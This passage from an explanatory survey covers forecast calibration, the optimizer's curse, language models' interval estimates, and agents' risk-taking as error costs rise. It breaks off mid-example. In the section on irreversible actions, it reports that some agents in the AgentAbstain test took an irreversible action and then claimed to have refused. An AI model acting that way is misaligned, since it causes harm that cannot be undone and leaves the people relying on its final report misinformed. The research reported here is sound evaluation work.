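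Neither score accounts for the absolute size of the stakes. In the derivation, each user's two possible losses add up to 1. Someone who stands to gain $10 or lose $90 has the same threshold as someone who stands to gain $10 million or lose $90 million, and they count equally in the score. An evaluator who knows the stakes can multiply each statement's Brier score by them. Honesty still gives the best expected score if the evaluator fixes the weight before the outcome and it doesn't depend on the forecast. Giving forecasts extra weight after a disaster, by contrast, rewards exaggeration.

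### No surprises and no regrets

A good average score doesn't tell users whether they can take the probabilities at face value. Gopalan and colleagues describe two guarantees that would allow them to do so:

- No surprises: the average loss that users calculate from the probabilities is the average loss they suffer.
- No regrets: users could not have done better by responding to the same probabilities in some other way.

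Zhao and colleagues show that under decision calibration, none of the users the guarantee covers would do better by following another covered user's decision rule.

For yes/no statements, ordinary calibration provides both guarantees to every user whose losses are the same from one statement to the next. The proof is short. Take all the statements made with confidence p, and let ℓ(1, a) and ℓ(0, a) be the losses from action a when a statement is true and when it is false. A share p of the statements are true, so the average loss is

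p·ℓ(1, a) + (1 − p)·ℓ(0, a).

If a forecaster is calibrated, a user who trusts the forecast can correctly calculate the average payoff of each action, so the action that looks best is the best. Gopalan and Hu also prove the converse, that if a forecaster is not calibrated, users would do better in some decision by reinterpreting the probabilities.

Even the earlier forecaster who always gives a 30% chance of rain, and is right on average, provides both guarantees. The umbrella owner, whose threshold is 10%, carries it every day, expects to lose an average of 0.07 a day, and does. Always leaving it at home would lose 0.27 a day. A forecaster who knew which days would be wet could reduce the loss to zero, but the guarantee is only relative to other ways of using the same forecasts.

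Zhao and colleagues limit the number of actions each user can choose from, since a hospital, for example, may have hundreds of possible diagnoses but only a few treatments. With this limit, the data needed to correct a model grow much more slowly as the number of possible outcomes increases. Their method improved decisions based on two image classifiers, one of which identified skin lesions.

Forecasts of a quantity need more care. Suppose a builder correctly forecasts that a group of projects will finish 10 days late on average. A client loses nothing for the first 20 days of delay and $1,000 for each day after that. If every project is 10 days late, the client loses nothing. If nine in ten are on time and the other is 100 days late, the average delay is the same, but the client loses an average of $8,000 per project. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration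 for Nonlinear Loss Functions*, point out that most such guarantees require the loss to be proportional to the forecast quantity. This is always true for yes/no statements, but not for many losses that depend on quantities, especially if users are averse to risk. Tang and colleagues extend the guarantee to some of these losses, if users switch gradually between actions as the predicted losses change instead of always taking the one that looks best.

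### What does miscalibration cost?

No real forecaster is perfectly calibrated, so users also need to know how much the errors could reduce their payoffs. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, propose a measure called the calibration decision loss. For a single decision, they calculate how much more a user would have gained by replacing each stated probability with the frequency at which predictions given that probability came true. The calibration decision loss is the largest such gain across all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1.

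Their example is a forecaster who says 40% half the time and 60% the other half, when the true frequencies are 20% and 80%. The expected calibration error is 0.2. But someone with a threshold of 50% loses nothing, because they hold back at both 40% and 20% and act at both 60% and 80%. Someone with λ = 2 has a threshold of 67%, so they hold back at a stated 60%, although acting at the true 80% would be worth 0.4 on average. Since this happens half the time, they lose an average of 0.2 per statement because of the miscalibration.

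Hu and Wu prove that the calibration decision loss lies between the square of the ECE and twice the ECE, so an ECE of 0.1 allows a decision loss anywhere from 0.01 to 0.2. The loss tends to be near the lower end if the forecasts are spread out. If they are all 10 points too high, miscalibration affects a given user only when the user's threshold for acting lies between the forecast and the true probability. This happens for about one forecast in ten, and the user loses little each time. A forecaster who says 90% every time, when 80% of the statements are true, has the same ECE but can mislead the same user on every statement, and the decision loss is 0.11.

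The limit of 1 on payoffs is a convention. Multiplying the payoffs multiplies the loss by the same factor, so the user has to supply the scale. With a calibration decision loss of 0.01, trusting the forecaster can cost up to $0.20 per statement on average when the payoffs range over $20, and up to $500 when they range over $50,000.

Calibration errors that look negligible can also lead to bad decisions. Hartline and colleagues describe a forecaster who gives a 50.01% chance of rain on half of all days, all of which are dry, and 49.99% on the rest, all of which are wet. Changing each forecast by 0.01 percentage points, to 50%, would make the forecaster perfectly calibrated. But someone who takes an umbrella only when the chance of rain is above 50% would carry it on every dry day and leave it at home on every wet one. Hartline and colleagues show that adding a little random noise to such forecasts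 limits the harm, because users whose thresholds are close to the forecast no longer make the same mistake every time.

This sensitivity makes the calibration decision loss hard to measure. Gopalan and colleagues show that no finite sample is enough to estimate it in general, because each distinct probability might need its own correction. Estimation becomes practical if the evaluator considers only corrections that never reverse the order of two forecasts. Several standard recalibration methods already have this restriction.

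### A thousand answers at 90%

All these guarantees assume that the same mistake always does the same amount of harm. Suppose a language model gives 1,000 answers, each with 90% confidence, and 100 are wrong, so it is perfectly calibrated. An error would do 1 unit of harm in 900 of the answers and 100 units in each of the others.

| Answers | Number | Cost of an error | Errors expected at 90% | Actual errors | Predicted loss | Actual loss |
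|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 900 | 1 | 90 | 50 | 90 | 50 |
| Costly | 100 | 100 | 10 | 50 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 100 | 100 | 1,090 | 5,050 |

A user who relies on all the answers loses almost five times as much as predicted.

Overconfidence in high-stakes answers can also lead users to decisions they regret. Suppose a user gets 100 such answers, each stated with 90% confidence. Relying on an answer gains the user 20 if it is right and loses them 100 if it is wrong, so it is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 100/120, or 83%. The user therefore relies on all the answers and expects to gain 800 in total. But half of them are wrong, so the user loses 4,000 and would have done better to ignore them all.

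When every answer has the same stated confidence, the size of the surprise has a simple formula. Let s be the cost of an error on a given answer, and let e be 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. For a calibrated model, the actual loss per answer exceeds the predicted loss by

E[s·e] − E[s]·E[e],

which is the covariance between cost and error. In the example it is 5.05 − 10.9 × 0.1 = 3.96 per answer. Ordinary calibration predicts the total loss correctly if errors are no more common among costly answers than among cheap ones. If they are more common, the model will underestimate the loss, however well calibrated it is overall.

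To rule this out, calibration must hold within each level of stakes:

Pr(Y = 1 | stated confidence = p, stakes = s) = p, for every p and s,

where Y is 1 if the answer is right. The short proof above then works separately for each level, and both guarantees return. The condition is a form of multicalibration, with levels of stakes as the groups. In the example, the model would have to say 94.4% for the cheap answers and 50% for the costly ones, and the predicted loss would be 5,050.

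A model should state lower confidence on high-stakes questions only if it gets more of them wrong. Fantl and McGrath allow this exception, where the stakes are a sign of something relevant to the truth. Questions about whether a ruling supports a client may matter more than questions about dates and also be harder, and a model should be less confident if they are harder. But if a court doubles its fines for citing invented rulings, the chance that a particular ruling exists stays the same. The model should give the same probability as before, and the lawyer should require a higher probability before citing the ruling.

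Calibration is harder to verify at each level of stakes because high-stakes cases are usually rare. If 100 high-stakes answers are spread evenly over ten levels of confidence, only ten are at 90%. A calibrated model would get one of those ten wrong on average, but it would get three or more wrong about 7% of the time by chance.

### Choosing the option that looks best

Even if errors are unrelated to the stakes, choosing between options can make estimates too optimistic. Smith and Winkler (2006) show in *The optimizer's curse* that people who pick the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated.

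Suppose three projects are each worth zero, and an analyst estimates the value of each with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three is 0.85 on average. Someone who chooses that project and trusts its estimate will expect to gain 0.85 on average but will gain nothing. The highest estimate averages 1.54 with ten worthless projects and 2.04 with 30.

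The effect is smaller when one option is clearly better, since that option will usually be chosen without a lucky error. If the true values of the three projects are one unit apart, the analyst picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen project by 0.54 on average. The original paper gave this overestimate as 0.22 because of a simulation mistake, which *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixed. If the values are three units apart, the average overestimate is 0.07.

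The same happens in reverse when people minimise losses. If three safety measures would lead to the same expected loss, and the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of $1 million, the loss under the measure with the lowest estimate will on average be about $850,000 higher than estimated. The least certain estimates cause most of this kind of error. Suppose two projects are worthless, and the errors in their estimated values have standard deviations of 1 and 10. The higher estimate averages 4.0, almost entirely because of the occasions when it belongs to the second project. Choosing between a familiar risk and one with a fat tail is similar, because the size of the second is much harder to estimate.

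Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust the estimates before choosing, which they call "disciplined skepticism". If the true values of such projects have a mean m and a standard deviation τ, and the errors have a standard deviation σ, the adjusted estimate under normal distributions is

m + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (estimate − m).

For worthless projects, m and τ are both zero, so the adjustment sets every estimate to zero. If m is zero and τ and σ are both 1, it halves each estimate. The adjusted estimates are calibrated, which means they are right on average over the projects that receive the same estimate. For example, projects with an adjusted estimate of 1 are worth 1 on average. Someone choosing between projects needs this property. It differs from unbiasedness, which means being right on average over many attempts to value the same project.

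The adjustment depends on knowing how much the true values vary. A blog post with the same title, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), points out that Smith and Winkler's paper and another from the following year both use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can infer this variation from the estimates. If the errors have a variance of 1 and the estimates for a large group of projects also have a variance of about 1, the projects' true values probably differ very little. If the estimates have a variance of 2, the true values have a variance of about 1. Three estimates are too few to show how much the true values vary.

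Choosing the highest of several estimates of the same thing can mislead, even if each estimate is calibrated. Suppose two advisers value the same project, each with an independent error of standard deviation 1, and each correctly halves the result to allow for this error. A client who always believes the higher figure will overestimate the project by 0.28 on average, because the client ignores the evidence in the lower figure. Someone who asks a language model for several estimates and keeps the most attractive one makes the same mistake.

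## How well do language models state their uncertainty about quantities?

Correcting for the optimizer's curse requires knowing how uncertain each estimate is. Language models can express this uncertainty as a range or a distribution, but their ranges are usually too narrow. In several tests from 2025 and 2026, models' 90% intervals contained the true value about 60% to 80% of the time, and some did much worse. In psychology experiments, people's 90% intervals are also too narrow, often containing the true value only about half the time.

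### Forecasts of simulated worlds

Researchers can rerun a simulated world many times from the same point to see how often each outcome occurs. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) gave 24 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, written reports on the state of such worlds and asked them for five percentiles of quantities such as population at several later dates. It then compared their answers with the results of 1,000 reruns.

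One world was FreeCiv, a strategy game with five competing civilizations. The range between a model's 5th and 95th percentiles should have contained 90% of the outcomes, but it contained only 22% to 77%, depending on the model. Part of the shortfall may be unavoidable, because the reruns started from the complete state of the game and the models saw only a summary. Lee and colleagues also used each model's lowest reasoning setting, which may have hurt the results. But in simulated epidemics, only 7 of the 24 models beat a standard epidemic formula that used only the report, so better forecasts were possible.

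The models often underestimated how large quantities could become. At the longest horizon in FreeCiv, 56% of outcomes exceeded the models' 75th percentile, when only 25% should have. Lee and colleagues found the same error in forecasts of real measles cases in US states from 1928 to 1962. In forecasts made twenty weeks ahead, an average of 82% of outcomes exceeded the 75th percentile, and all 28 models tested on the measles data placed that percentile too low. Such forecasts may be too low overall as well as too narrow.

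Yet the models gave rare events too much probability. Lee and colleagues selected 940 yes/no questions about events that occurred in at most 5% of reruns of a city simulator. These events had an average probability of 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. Selecting questions by their true probability exaggerates this error, because even a good forecaster with limited information can't tell which unlikely events are the rarest. A model that overstates the chance of a rare disaster may still understate how high a number will go.

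### Forecasts of the news

In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 models 1,000 numerical questions about news from September 2025 to January 2026, such as the size of the year's silver shortage. The models could search an archive of earlier articles before giving a 90% interval. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with the correct answer inside its interval 79% of the time, followed by Grok 4 with 76% and GPT-5.4 with 75%. DeepSeek v3.2 came last with 62%.

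Coverage was above 80% for most models when the true answer was between 1 and 10, but below 65% for most when it was above 100,000. Part of the decline comes from sorting questions by their true answers, which makes even a calibrated forecaster look worse on the questions with the highest answers.

All the models gave wider intervals, relative to the answer, on questions where their estimates were less accurate, but they didn't widen them enough. They also widened their intervals too little when Qin and Andriushchenko asked for a higher confidence level. When three models were tested at 80%, 90% and 95% confidence, the gap between requested and actual coverage grew with the confidence level. More reasoning helped some models. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 65% coverage at low effort to 73% at high effort, while GPT-5.1 stayed between 76% and 78%.

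An interval can miss the true value because it is too short or because it is in the wrong place. In *CausalDS* (2026), a test of how well AI agents estimate cause and effect from data, 72% of the 95% intervals that missed were centred within 25% of the true value but were too short, and 27% had a central estimate that was further off. The second kind of miss became more common when the relevant variables were measured badly. Wider intervals would therefore fix most of these misses but not all. In *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (2026), eight models predicted how well various algorithms would perform. Their ranges were 8 to 27 times as wide as the true confidence intervals, yet the best model had only 39% coverage, against 37% for random guessing.

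Few studies directly compare models with people. In a pilot for the June version of *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), ten members of the public forecast 24 quantities in simulated games by dividing probability among five ranges. Their combined forecast had a CRPS of 0.154, slightly worse than the 0.152 for spreading the probability evenly across the ranges. The sample is too small to tell whether models do better.

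### Capable models and runaway growth

More capable models sometimes give worse distributions. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) tested 28 models on an earlier version of the FreeCiv questions. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The rank correlation between capability and accuracy, measured by CRPS, was +0.67 for the nearest date and −0.42 for the furthest. However, more capable models did better on yes/no questions about the same games.

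To find the cause, Merrill and colleagues generated 50 artificial epidemics that grew exponentially until an intervention brought them down. They gave the models only the growth phase, as a list of numbers. More capable models detected the exponential growth and raised their upper percentiles accordingly, which left them much too high after the decline. The correlation between capability and accuracy was −0.62, compared with +0.61 in a version with linear growth and a similar fall.

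The pattern also appeared for COVID-19 cases, US house prices after 2005 and hyperinflation. The researchers selected these episodes because a trend had broken, which favours anyone who expects less growth. Their measles data are better evidence because they cover every usable season in the period. In those data, the correlation 20 weeks ahead was −0.41.

The later study by Lee and colleagues suggests that the problem is less general. On its FreeCiv questions, more capable models gave better distributions at every horizon, with an overall correlation of 0.59. The study included newer models and different questions, and it checked each forecast against 1,000 continuations of the game instead of one.

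For measles, one study finds upper percentiles that are too low, and the other finds that capable models lose accuracy by setting them too high. Both can be true if the percentiles are usually a little too low and occasionally far too high. Suppose a model's 75th percentile is 100 cases below the outcome in nine seasons and 10,000 above it in the tenth. Outcomes exceed it 90% of the time, but the nine low forecasts add only 675 to the pinball loss, while the high one adds 2,500. Counting how often outcomes exceed the percentile reveals the frequent small errors, while the pinball loss mainly reflects the rare large one.

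### Asking for 99% certainty

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) describes FermiEval, the test that most clearly shows models' weak response to requests for more certainty. Its questions come from a school science competition and ask for an order of magnitude, such as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania (about 10¹³). The paper tested small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The prompt allowed brief reasoning, then asked for an interval from 10^L to 10^U at a given confidence level, with L and U as whole numbers.

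On average, the 99% intervals contained the answer only about 65% of the time. GPT-4o-mini's intervals contained it 63% of the time when prompted for 90% intervals, 59% for 95%, and 64% for 99%. Its average interval score at the 99% level was 238, where each power of ten by which an interval misses adds 200. Since 36% of the intervals missed, this implies that those misses were off by about three powers of ten on average, or a factor of 1,000.

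Epstein and colleagues propose an explanation that they call the perception tunnel. Suppose a model has inferred a full distribution for the answer, but each response uses only a random slice containing a share β of the probability, as if that slice were the whole distribution. A 99% interval then covers 99% of the slice, which is only 0.99 × β of the full distribution. If β is 65% and the full distribution is accurate, intervals requested at 90%, 95% and 99% should contain the true answer 59%, 62% and 64% of the time. GPT-4o-mini's coverage was close to these figures, but a model that gave the same interval at every requested level would fit the results about as well.

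A more distinctive prediction of the hypothesis is that the interval should shift up or down each time a question is repeated, with both ends moving together, because the slice moves at random. With a β of 65%, the lower end of a 99% interval could fall anywhere from the bottom of the full distribution to about its 35th percentile. If repeated answers are nearly identical, the hypothesis is wrong.

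Epstein and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, pooling many answers would recover the full interval. A 99% interval would run from the 0.5th percentile of all the lower ends to the 99.5th percentile of all the upper ends. They have not tested this. If the pooled intervals still missed a third of the correct answers, either the tunnel does not exist or the full distribution was inaccurate.

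### Correcting the intervals afterwards

An evaluator can repair the coverage without knowing why the intervals are too narrow. Epstein and colleagues use conformal prediction, a method that widens new intervals according to how badly earlier ones missed. It has four steps:

1. Collect the model's intervals for n questions with known answers. FermiEval uses 500.
2. For each question, calculate how far the answer y lies outside the interval, s = max(L − y, y − U), where L, U and y are powers of ten. This is negative if the answer is inside.
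3. Sort these values from smallest to largest and take number k, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up and 1 − α is the desired coverage. For 99% and 500 questions, k is 496, so the value is the fifth largest.
4. Move both ends of every new interval outwards by this value.

If the fifth-largest miss is six powers of ten, the correction extends every interval by that much at both ends, so 10³ to 10⁵ becomes 10⁻³ to 10¹¹. The corrected intervals for new questions will contain the answer at least 99% of the time on average, provided that those questions resemble the old ones. In FermiEval, the correction brought coverage close to the requested level for all three models.

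It also improved the interval score, even though the intervals were wider. The 54% reduction given in the abstract matches GPT-4o-mini's at the 99% level, where the score fell from 238 to 109. Averaged over the three models, the score fell by 59% at the 99% level, 28% at 95% and 25% at 90%.

The guarantee holds only on average across questions. Every interval widens by the same amount, so intervals for easy questions are wider than necessary, and those for hard questions may still be too narrow. The correction also needs enough past misses to show how large a rare one can be. With 500 questions, it can guarantee at most about 99.8% coverage, and only by widening every interval by the size of the worst miss.

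### What is a model's estimate worth?

Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *OPENESTIMATE*, asked models to estimate 178 averages and other statistics calculated from US health surveys, job advertisements and records of company funding. To make the answers hard to look up, they mostly used randomly chosen subgroups, such as adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. For each statistic, the models chose a normal, lognormal or beta distribution and set its parameters. The researchers compared these distributions with what someone could learn from a little real data.

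The baseline was a distribution calculated from five random members of the group, such as five patients, with almost no prior assumptions. The table divides each model's CRPS by the baseline's, so a value below 1 means the model's distribution was better than the one calculated from five real observations.

| Model | Company funding | Health | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1.01 | 1.17 | 2.42 |
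| o3-mini | 0.99 | 1.35 | 3.17 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.04 | 1.65 | 2.50 |
| GPT-4o | 1.10 | 1.86 | 3.31 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.13 | 2.76 | 4.56 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.74 | 19.17 | 10.56 |

Only o3-mini beat the baseline, and only just, on company funding. The smallest Llama model often misread the units.

The ratios near 1 for company funding may reflect the baseline more than the models. Renda and colleagues found that o4-mini's central estimate was closer to the truth than the baseline's in 51% of cases, whether the baseline used five companies or 30. For jobs, that share fell from 37% to 9% as the sample grew. If company funding has a fat tail, that would explain why more data helped the baseline so little there.

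A model's distribution can still be useful when combined with data. In 82% of cases, updating o4-mini's distribution with data from 30 companies gave a better estimate than the data alone.

The models' confidence did not reliably indicate their accuracy. In the health data, they tended to give wider distributions when their estimates were worse, but this did not hold consistently for jobs or company funding. Someone choosing between investments therefore could not rely on the stated uncertainty to decide which estimates to discount most. Even the best models were overconfident about company funding. Including 80% of the true values took about three standard deviations on either side of their central estimates, compared with 1.3 for a calibrated normal distribution. Changing the prompt, the reasoning effort or the randomness of the output made little difference.

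How useful a model's knowledge is also depends on the subject. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) estimates how many real observations a conventional statistical model would need to match a language model's predictions about people. It would need at least 590 to predict whether someone owns a home and at least 41 to predict drinking. For smoking, the researchers could not rule out that one would be enough.

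### Do models know more than they state?

If a model had an accurate distribution internally and only stated it badly, better ways of reading it out would solve much of the problem. FermiEval offers some support for this. Epstein and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini answer with a single whole number and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens. They then added numbers to a set, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeded the desired level. These sets contained the correct answer 85%, 89% and 90% of the time at the 90%, 95% and 99% levels, far more often than the model's stated intervals did.

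However, the interval score improved only at the two higher levels. At 90%, it worsened from 27.9 to 33.3, so the width of the intervals or the size of the remaining misses outweighed the extra coverage. The two methods also used different prompts, and only the prompt for stated intervals allowed reasoning, which could itself have made the model more confident.

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity with a probe, a small network trained to predict something from that activity. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) gave Llama-2-7B series of numbers and sampled 100 predictions of the next number in each. They trained probes to predict the percentiles of those samples before the model had written anything. On artificial series, the probes' 90% intervals contained about 91% of the samples.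 That share fell to 68% when they applied probes trained on artificial series to real data.

The internal activity therefore contains information about how widely the model's answers will vary. But Piskorz and colleagues checked the intervals against the model's own samples, so an overconfident model would pass the test as easily as a calibrated one. When they compared single predictions with the true next number, the probes were about as accurate as the average of the model's samples, which gives no evidence that the internal activity contains a better estimate. Biggs and Willis (2026) report in *LLM Flow Processes for Text-Conditioned Regression* that distributions read from token probabilities can be too wide, so the probabilities inside a model are not always closer to the truth.

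Models' forecasts sometimes fail to reflect facts that the models can state when asked. When Merrill and colleagues asked models directly about the episodes in the hyperinflation tests, the models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 cases. The more capable models still did worse than the less capable ones when told what the numbers represented. Claude Opus 4.6, forecasting 1980s Brazilian prices, wrote that a currency reform might stabilise them, but it still followed the trend, and its median forecasts were about seven million times too high.

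None of this establishes that models' internal distributions are better than the ones they state. A direct test would score both distributions against the true answers, using the same questions and the same prompt.

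## Do AI agents take more care when errors cost more?

Overconfidence does the most damage when someone acts on it. A language model working as an agent acts on its own estimates as it uses tools to carry out a task. It should therefore require more certainty before taking a step that could do serious harm, but in the most direct test so far, models required hardly any more certainty before such steps.

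### A thousandfold rise in the penalty

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a test called RiskEval. They asked ten models to answer questions and state their confidence, and told them that a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost λ points, and the reply "ABSTAIN" earned nothing. They varied λ from 0.1 to 100 and kept the rest of the prompt the same. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest of the three.

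As the penalty for a wrong answer rose, the models' average confidence and the share of questions they declined barely changed. They were right not to change their confidence, because a penalty is not evidence about whether an answer is true, but they should have declined more questions. The confidence needed to make answering worthwhile rises from 9% when the penalty, λ, is 0.1 to 91% when it is 10 and 99% when it is 100. GPT-5-mini's average confidence on the hardest set was 67%, so it should have declined most of those questions at the higher penalties.

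The table shows the loss in score for five of the models. Wang and colleagues divided the points by 1 + λ so that scores under different penalties could be compared. The scores are averages over penalties of 10 or more. "Own confidence" is the score a model would have received if it had answered only when its stated confidence was high enough.

| Model | Hardest set, actual | Hardest set, own confidence | GPQA Diamond, actual | GPQA Diamond, own confidence |
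|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.517 | −0.169 | −0.063 | 0.007 |
| GPT-5-mini | −0.537 | −0.087 | −0.181 | 0.007 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.688 | −0.004 | −0.274 | 0.000 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −0.853 | −0.169 | −0.289 | −0.019 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | −0.610 | −0.033 | −0.107 | 0.002 |

If λ is 100, GPT-5-mini's −0.537 means losing 54 points per question. It would have avoided most of that loss by following its own confidence. But on the hardest set, a model that declined every question would have scored 0, better than any of the ten models would have done by following their confidence. Most of the improvement on that set therefore comes from answering less, and the remaining loss comes from overconfidence.

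The GPQA Diamond results are better evidence that the models failed to use useful information. GPT-5-mini was fairly well calibrated on that benchmark, with an expected calibration error of 0.09. If it had acted on its own confidence, its score averaged over all penalties, including the low ones, would have risen from 0.25 to 0.32. On school mathematics, acting on confidence would have helped little. GPT-5-nano would have done slightly worse, because it was nearly always right but only 81% confident on average.

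Wang and colleagues then added an instruction to use the stated confidence to decide whether to answer, and to abstain when it was too low. This made almost no difference. However, both versions of the prompt also included the phrase "provide your best answer", which may have encouraged the models to answer. The researchers didn't give the models a threshold because they wanted to see whether the models would adjust by themselves.

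### Contracts for a dollar

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that models made more sensible decisions. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, each of which paid $1 for correct code and cost $1 for incorrect code. Before writing any code, the model estimated its chance of success and accepted or declined the contract. If it accepted, it then learned whether its code had worked. The researchers ran 512 of these sequences. They chose tasks so that a model could solve half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average.

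The decisions closely followed the stated probabilities. For each level of accumulated profit, Barkan and colleagues found the probability threshold that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones, and these thresholds correctly classified nearly all of the decisions.

However, the models made poor decisions because they overestimated their chances of success. Even after repeated failures, all of them still estimated their chance of success at more than 50%. GPT-4.1 hardly changed how many contracts it accepted and roughly broke even. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's acceptance rate fell to about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose, although it was still overconfident.

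Claude could do this because it was risk-averse, as all the models were to some degree. Someone who only wants to maximise profit should accept any contract with more than a 50% chance of success. A model that requires 70% is giving a dollar lost 2.3 times as much weight as a dollar gained. Such caution would reduce profits if the model's probabilities were accurate, but here it made up for some of the overconfidence.

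Barkan and colleagues call the decisions approximately rational, but their standard is lenient. They fitted the thresholds to the decisions, so a model passes if it applies almost any threshold consistently. A model that accepts nearly every contract passes easily, because a very low threshold fits its decisions.

### Do the two results conflict?

The findings are compatible if models use a confidence threshold that doesn't change with the stakes. Suppose a model acts whenever it is at least 70% sure. Its decisions would look consistent on contracts that always pay or cost a dollar. In RiskEval, the same threshold would make it much too cautious when λ is 0.1 and much too bold when λ is 100.

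The experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, in which models could decline questions without any stated penalty, supports this explanation. The researchers estimated an implicit threshold for each model. To check that the models weren't simply declining hard questions, they accounted for each question's difficulty, which they measured by having GPT-4o answer it 20 times.

A fixed threshold doesn't explain everything, because the models in RiskEval seldom declined even when their confidence was modest. The format probably matters too. Barkan and colleagues asked for a decision before any work began, reported each failure, and urged models to decline contracts they weren't confident about. Repeating their experiment with a $100 penalty would show whether models adjust to the stakes in this format.

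Earlier research suggests that AI agents take more care when errors carry larger penalties, at least to some extent. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes an experiment with multiple-choice questions in which leading models declined to answer more often as the penalty for errors grew, though not in the way that would have earned the most points. They chose better when researchers posed the decision on its own, or split it into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score. The paper also describes a study in which researchers instructed models to answer only above a given level of confidence. Models declined more often as the level rose, but GPT-4o declined 47% of the questions when the level was 10%.

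*I-CALM* (2026) reports that GPT-5 mini responded much more to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for errors. At first, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one −1 and abstaining 0.4, so the model should have answered only when it was more than 70% confident. Under these rules, 41.8% of the answers it gave were wrong. Raising the penalty to 100 should have raised the threshold to 99.4%, but 42.5% of its answers were still wrong. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 reduced the share of wrong answers to 28.5%, though the model should then have abstained every time, since a right answer still earned only 1 point.

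In *I-CALM*, multiplying all the payoffs by the same number made almost no difference, which is correct because the threshold stays the same. Together, these experiments suggest that models can act on their confidence but often fail to work out how much confidence a penalty requires. The models in RiskEval date from 2025, and later ones may do better.

### Overconfidence on long tasks

Even an agent with the right threshold will take bad risks if it overestimates its chances of success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied this overconfidence on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a test in which agents make substantial changes to real software. A separate copy of the same model, which could read the code but not run it, estimated the chance of success at several stages.

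| Model | Actual success | Estimate before starting | Three-quarters through | Reviewing the finished code | Reviewing it for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

Gemini 3 Pro had the widest gap after finishing, with an estimated success rate of 77% and an actual rate of 22%. Suppose a company gains 1 from each working change it accepts and loses 1 from each broken one. If it trusted the 77% estimate, it would expect to gain 0.54 per change, but at the actual success rate it would lose 0.56 on average.

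Drops in confidence during the work gave little warning of failure, because confidence fell about as much in successful attempts as in failed ones. Claude's fell slightly more in the successful ones. Asking the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models, but for GPT-5.2-Codex it lowered the estimates for good and bad code equally, so a simple statistical correction worked better.

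*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap when five models with publicly available weights answered difficult questions, mostly by searching the web. Halfway through an attempt, the models were 77% confident on average, but only 31% of the attempts succeeded. That 31% probably covers only longer attempts, since the researchers analysed progress only in those with at least 11 steps. Across all attempts, success rates on the three question sets ranged from 32% to 50%.

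By the end, average confidence had fallen to 65% and had become a much better predictor of success. Given one successful and one failed attempt, final confidence was higher for the successful one about 85% of the time, compared with about 60% for confidence at the halfway point. Li and colleagues think early confidence is less informative because agents often abandon the line of search it was based on. On one question set, agents changed their line of search at least once in 87% of attempts. Restarting after an attempt ended with low confidence also gave better results than interrupting an attempt when confidence dropped.

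Confidence does not always fall as work proceeds. When Barkan and colleagues questioned agents after every step of a software task, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Those agents judged their own unfinished work, whereas Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate copy of the agent to judge it. The models with a reasoning mode were no better calibrated than the others.

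Developers can correct some of this overconfidence. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) measured an expected calibration error of 0.66 for agents' stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam. They reduced it to 0.03 with a formula that uses token probabilities from the whole attempt. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small agent to predict its own success and cut the error from 0.42 to below 0.12. But these studies count every failure equally, so they don't show whether overconfidence is worse on tasks where failure would do more harm.

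### Actions that cannot be undone

A wrong web search wastes a little time, while a payment to the wrong account may be impossible to recover. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents know when to hold back, using pairs of tasks, one they should carry out and one they should decline. An agent gets credit only for handling both correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores 0%, and random guessing scores at most 25%. Some agents took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused, which would mislead anyone who read only the final message.

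The test measures whether agents recognise when to stop, not whether they become more careful as the possible loss grows. In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) work out how careful an agent should be. In their example, an agent remembers a delivery address from two months ago. It may use the address for routine documents but should confirm it before sending something valuable. If it can't confirm the address, it should not send the item.

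They prove that raising the cost of an error can change the best choice from acting to checking, and then from checking to declining outright. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the address is out of date, declining to ship costs $10, and a check costs $1 and is right 95% of the time. If L is the loss from using a wrong address, the expected costs are:

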